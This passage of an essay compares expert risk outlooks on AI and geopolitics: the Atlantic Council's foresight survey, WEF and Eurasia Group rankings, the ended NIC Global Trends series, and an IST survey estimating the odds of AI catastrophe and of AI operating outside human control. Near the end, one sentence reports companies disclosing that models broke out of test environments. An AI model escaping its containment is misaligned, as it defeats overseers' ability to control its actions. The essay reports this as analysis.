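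The experts also gave chatbots questions from the survey. The Atlantic Council shows the results in short videos, while the written version includes the experts' remarks but not the chatbots' answers. The experiment can't measure how well AI predicts the future, because most of the questions are about 2036. It can show whether chatbots agree with the respondents, but agreement is hard to interpret because the Council had already published three rounds of results online, and a chatbot trained on them could repeat the experts' opinions.

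### The experts' claims ten months later

The interviews appeared in February 2026, and at least one of the claims about AI's limits is already in doubt. Brookie said that AI "cannot produce new information" or expand the body of knowledge that people train it on. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026) overturned two standard assumptions in computer science. The first was that the time needed to check whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero must grow essentially as n². The new method lowers the exponent to 1.9992. The second concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

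The practical savings are tiny, but the results are new knowledge, and an AI produced them. In a note on the paper (October 2026), Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it.

Brookie did allow that AI could find "novel insights." If a proof counts only as an insight, and not as new information, because it follows from facts already known, then human mathematicians don't produce new information either.

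Brooking predicted that AI would soon reach "something that feels like a ceiling," because companies could not keep increasing computing power and energy exponentially. The October proof came eight months after the interviews, so AI had evidently not hit a ceiling in mathematics by then. He could still be right, since he gave no date and one proof is little evidence about other fields.

The experts were also skeptical about AI as a forecaster. DeBlanc-Knowles thought AI suited tasks with stable patterns and plenty of past data, such as forecasting near-term weather, but would not trust it to forecast world affairs, which depend so much on human decisions. Ray could imagine AI models and human forecasters making better predictions together. Herr thought a chatbot built for geopolitics and connected to a relevant database would give better answers than a general one, but that such a chatbot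 was still some way off.

The experts' reasons for doubting AI forecasts apply to people as well. DeBlanc-Knowles pointed out that an AI predicting the Super Bowl could not foresee the tackle that injures a star player, but neither could a human analyst. Careful human forecasters also give probabilities when an outcome is uncertain, so Ray's objection that AI is "probabilistic" and therefore not predictive would apply to them too. The survey did not require its respondents to give probabilities. A fair test would have chatbots and experts assign probabilities to the same events, with deadlines a few months away, and then compare their errors.

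## How it compares with other risk outlooks, and how it has been received

The Atlantic Council has published no estimate from its respondents of the chance that AI causes a global disaster. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 national security specialists in the United States to estimate that chance. They ran the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on the security risks of new technology.

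Three other well-known outlooks cover AI less directly. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts ranked AI against 32 other risks. *Top Risks 2026*, written by Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) for the consultancy Eurasia Group, lists AI among ten political risks. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, a 2021 essay, has several pages about AI in its chapter on technology.

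| Outlook | Who answers or writes | Question or task | Period | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Foresight 2036 | 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners | Will AI be good or bad for global affairs? | 10 years | 56% positive, 32% negative |
| World Economic Forum | Over 1,300 experts | How severe will each of 33 risks be? | 2 and 10 years | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
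| Bremmer and Kupchan | The heads of Eurasia Group | Name the top political risks | 1 year | 8th of 10 |
| National Intelligence Council | US intelligence analysts | Describe trends, uncertainties and scenarios | About 20 years | No ranking |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security specialists | How likely is AI to kill more than 10 million people? | To 2050 | 26% say at least a 10% chance |

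### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum asked its experts which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Four percent chose "adverse outcomes of AI technologies," which put AI eighth. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tariffs, sanctions and other economic tools against each other, came first with 18 percent.

Respondents also scored the severity of all 33 risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. AI came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Over ten years, it ranked below only extreme weather, ecosystem collapse, critical changes to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation.

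The Forum's ranking of AI as fifth out of 33 risks is compatible with the Council's survey, in which most respondents expect AI's effect over the same ten years to be positive. The ranking covers only harm, and someone who expects AI to do more good than harm can still think its harms will be worse than those of inflation or debt.

The ranking also does not show how likely an AI disaster is. The Forum asked respondents to score each risk's "likely impact," which they could read in different ways. Some may have scored how bad a disaster would be if it happened, while others may have given lower scores to disasters they thought improbable.

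The category is also broad. The World Economic Forum devotes a section of the report to AI's long-term effects on labor markets, society and the military, so respondents worried about unemployment and those worried about autonomous weapons could give the same high score. Misinformation and cyber insecurity, both of which AI can make worse, are listed separately and ranked fourth and eighth in the ten-year outlook. Fifth place may therefore understate how much of the respondents' worry involves AI.

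### Eurasia Group's list for 2026

Ian Bremmer, Eurasia Group's founder and president, and Cliff Kupchan, its chairman, forecast risks for a single year and don't rely on a survey. They rank their AI entry, "AI eats its users," eighth, behind risks such as a "US political revolution" under President Trump and China's deflation.

The title suggests that the main victims are the people who use AI products. In *Top Risks of 2026* (2026), Eurasia Group also expects this risk to make it even harder for European technology firms to catch up with American and Chinese ones, and for Europe to gain control of its own digital infrastructure.

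Eighth place seems low given the report's introduction, which Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026) quotes. In it, Bremmer and Kupchan call the AI boom "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created," with next to no governance. The ranking method probably explains the difference. According to AlterNet, Bremmer said in a video that they weigh each risk's impact, likelihood and imminence. A danger that may be ten years away scores low on imminence, however large it is.

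Forecasts about China show the same effect. Bremmer and Kupchan dismiss an imminent conflict between the United States and China as a "red herring" for 2026, while 70 percent of the Council's latest respondents expect China to attack Taiwan within ten years. These forecasts could both be right, since one covers a single year and the other covers a decade.

### The end of Global Trends

In March 2021, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) published *Global Trends 2040*, the seventh edition of the series that Burrows had once drafted. The NIC's Strategic Futures Group wrote it after consulting academics, African civil society groups, Asian business leaders and high school students in Washington. Like the Atlantic Council's scenarios, its five scenarios are not predictions.

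The National Intelligence Council expected AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, transform nearly all industries and disrupt the global labor force. It also warned that widespread use of AI, particularly in war, would raise the risk of deliberate misuse or unintended escalation. It marked the emergence of AGI as "unclear" on a chart of AI's development. The council mentioned "runaway AI" only in passing, listing it with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war in a paragraph on existential risks. It described such events as having a low probability but did not estimate that probability.

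No later edition has appeared. On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that she was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group. This was part of a reorganization meant to shrink the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) from nearly 2,000 employees to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025).

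The official reason, according to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, is that Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the edition due in 2025 and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. ODNI gave no examples, and outsiders can't check the charge because Gabbard scrapped the draft.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, denied that the Global Trends series had ever had a political agenda. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* also cites former officials who told The New York Times that the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels. A future president would struggle to revive the series quickly, since each edition takes months of work under the outgoing administration.

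The NIC still exists, but with less support than before. The CIA stopped co-writing assessments with it in 2025, according to the Reuters report *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and one intelligence official said the CIA had recently started co-writing some assessments with the NIC again.

The government still publishes a yearly threat report, and ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a section on AI. But it deals mainly with the next year, so it doesn't replace a study that looked two decades ahead. Anyone who wants a public, long-range outlook from Washington now has to rely on think tanks such as the Atlantic Council.

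### A survey that asked about catastrophe

The IST team recruited people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. It invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government or still did, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative and may overrepresent people who already see AI as an important issue.

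On the main question, 26 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reports that 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance. Respondents considered extinction much less likely, and a majority put the chance that AI would cause it within 50 years below 1 percent.

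They were far more worried about losing control of AI. When the team asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years, 87 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent. The median answer was 33 percent, but answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent. Evidently, many respondents either think that people could lose control of AI without 10 million deaths or were unwilling to put a number on the deaths.

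The press release wrongly says that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. That figure was the respondents' median estimate of the probability. The Atlantic Council has sometimes made the opposite mistake by treating a share of respondents as a probability.

IST's most prominent claim is that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That majority is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave a definite answer about both the risk and their limit, or about 34 people, who make up 31 percent of the whole sample. About nine of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, for instance between 1 and 5 percent, so it isn't clear that they think the risk is too high. The rest, 45 percent of the 56, clearly put it above their limit.

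### Hope and alarm in the same people

IST's respondents gave high estimates for loss of control, but they seem quite hopeful elsewhere in the survey. Asked where AI could do most for national security, 78 percent chose cybersecurity and defense, and 73 percent chose intelligence analysis and early warning. Only 2 percent saw no significant opportunities for the US military.

The same expert could seem optimistic about AI in one survey and worried in another without changing their mind. Suppose a foreign-policy expert expects AI to speed up medical research and economic growth but sees a 6 percent chance that it kills more than 10 million people by 2050. In the Council's survey, this person would probably be among the 56 percent who expect a positive effect. In IST's survey, they would be among the 40 percent who see at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. In the Forum's, they might give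 AI a low score for the next two years and a high one for the next ten.

Differences between the questions can't explain everything, though, because the Council and IST asked about nearly the same thing on AGI. IST described it as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 80 percent of respondents gave 2035 or earlier as their best guess. In the Council's survey, 58 percent expected AGI by 2036. The 22-point gap is well above the 9 or so points that chance could plausibly produce.

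IST's respondents may know more about AI, since most of them work on it, or they may have been drawn to the subject because they expected rapid progress. They also answered about half a year later. Several AI companies disclosed that summer that models had broken out of their test environments in serious security incidents, but IST's survey had already closed, so the disclosures can't explain the difference.

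### Reception and funding

The Atlantic Council (2023) chose five predictions for the press release on its first survey, covering Russia's possible collapse, the spread of nuclear weapons, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, greenhouse gas emissions and the troubles of democracies. None was about AI, although a majority of respondents expected AGI within ten years. The Council also described the respondents as evenly distributed across academia, the private sector, nonprofits and government, but only about one in six worked for a government.

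Some outside writers have been more interested in AI. *Brace Yourself*, an article about the 2024 edition on the website of the business network OpenExO, begins with AI and the gap between younger and older respondents. It repeats the Council's possible explanations for the gap and suggests another, that older people are more hopeful because they have seen more progress. The article ends by inviting readers to join the network, so it is weak evidence that the survey has influenced anyone's decisions.

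General readers could learn about the series from the Japan Times column on the first edition and Felton's IFLScience article on the latest. Felton's warning about self-selected respondents applies equally to IST's survey.

The Atlantic Council promotes its foresight team as "one of the world's premier strategic foresight shops." It also describes Global Foresight as its most widely read long-form publication, which may well be true but only compares the series with the Council's other long reports. A large readership doesn't show that officials or scholars have used the findings, or that the forecasts are good.

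The Council has also faced criticism for taking money from governments and companies, some of which have a stake in the policies it writes about. It points to its rule that authors alone are responsible for their conclusions. That rule addresses the charge that donors dictate conclusions, but the choice of questions can also slant a survey, and a donor could suggest a topic much more easily than change the answers of 447 people.

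The same concern applies to IST. Its survey had the support of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST has its own intellectual independence policy, with the same rule about authors. The survey's questions about catastrophe and acceptable risk are reasonable, but such a funder would also want them asked. Readers can judge the choice of questions when a survey team publishes its full questionnaire, as the Council did for its first survey.
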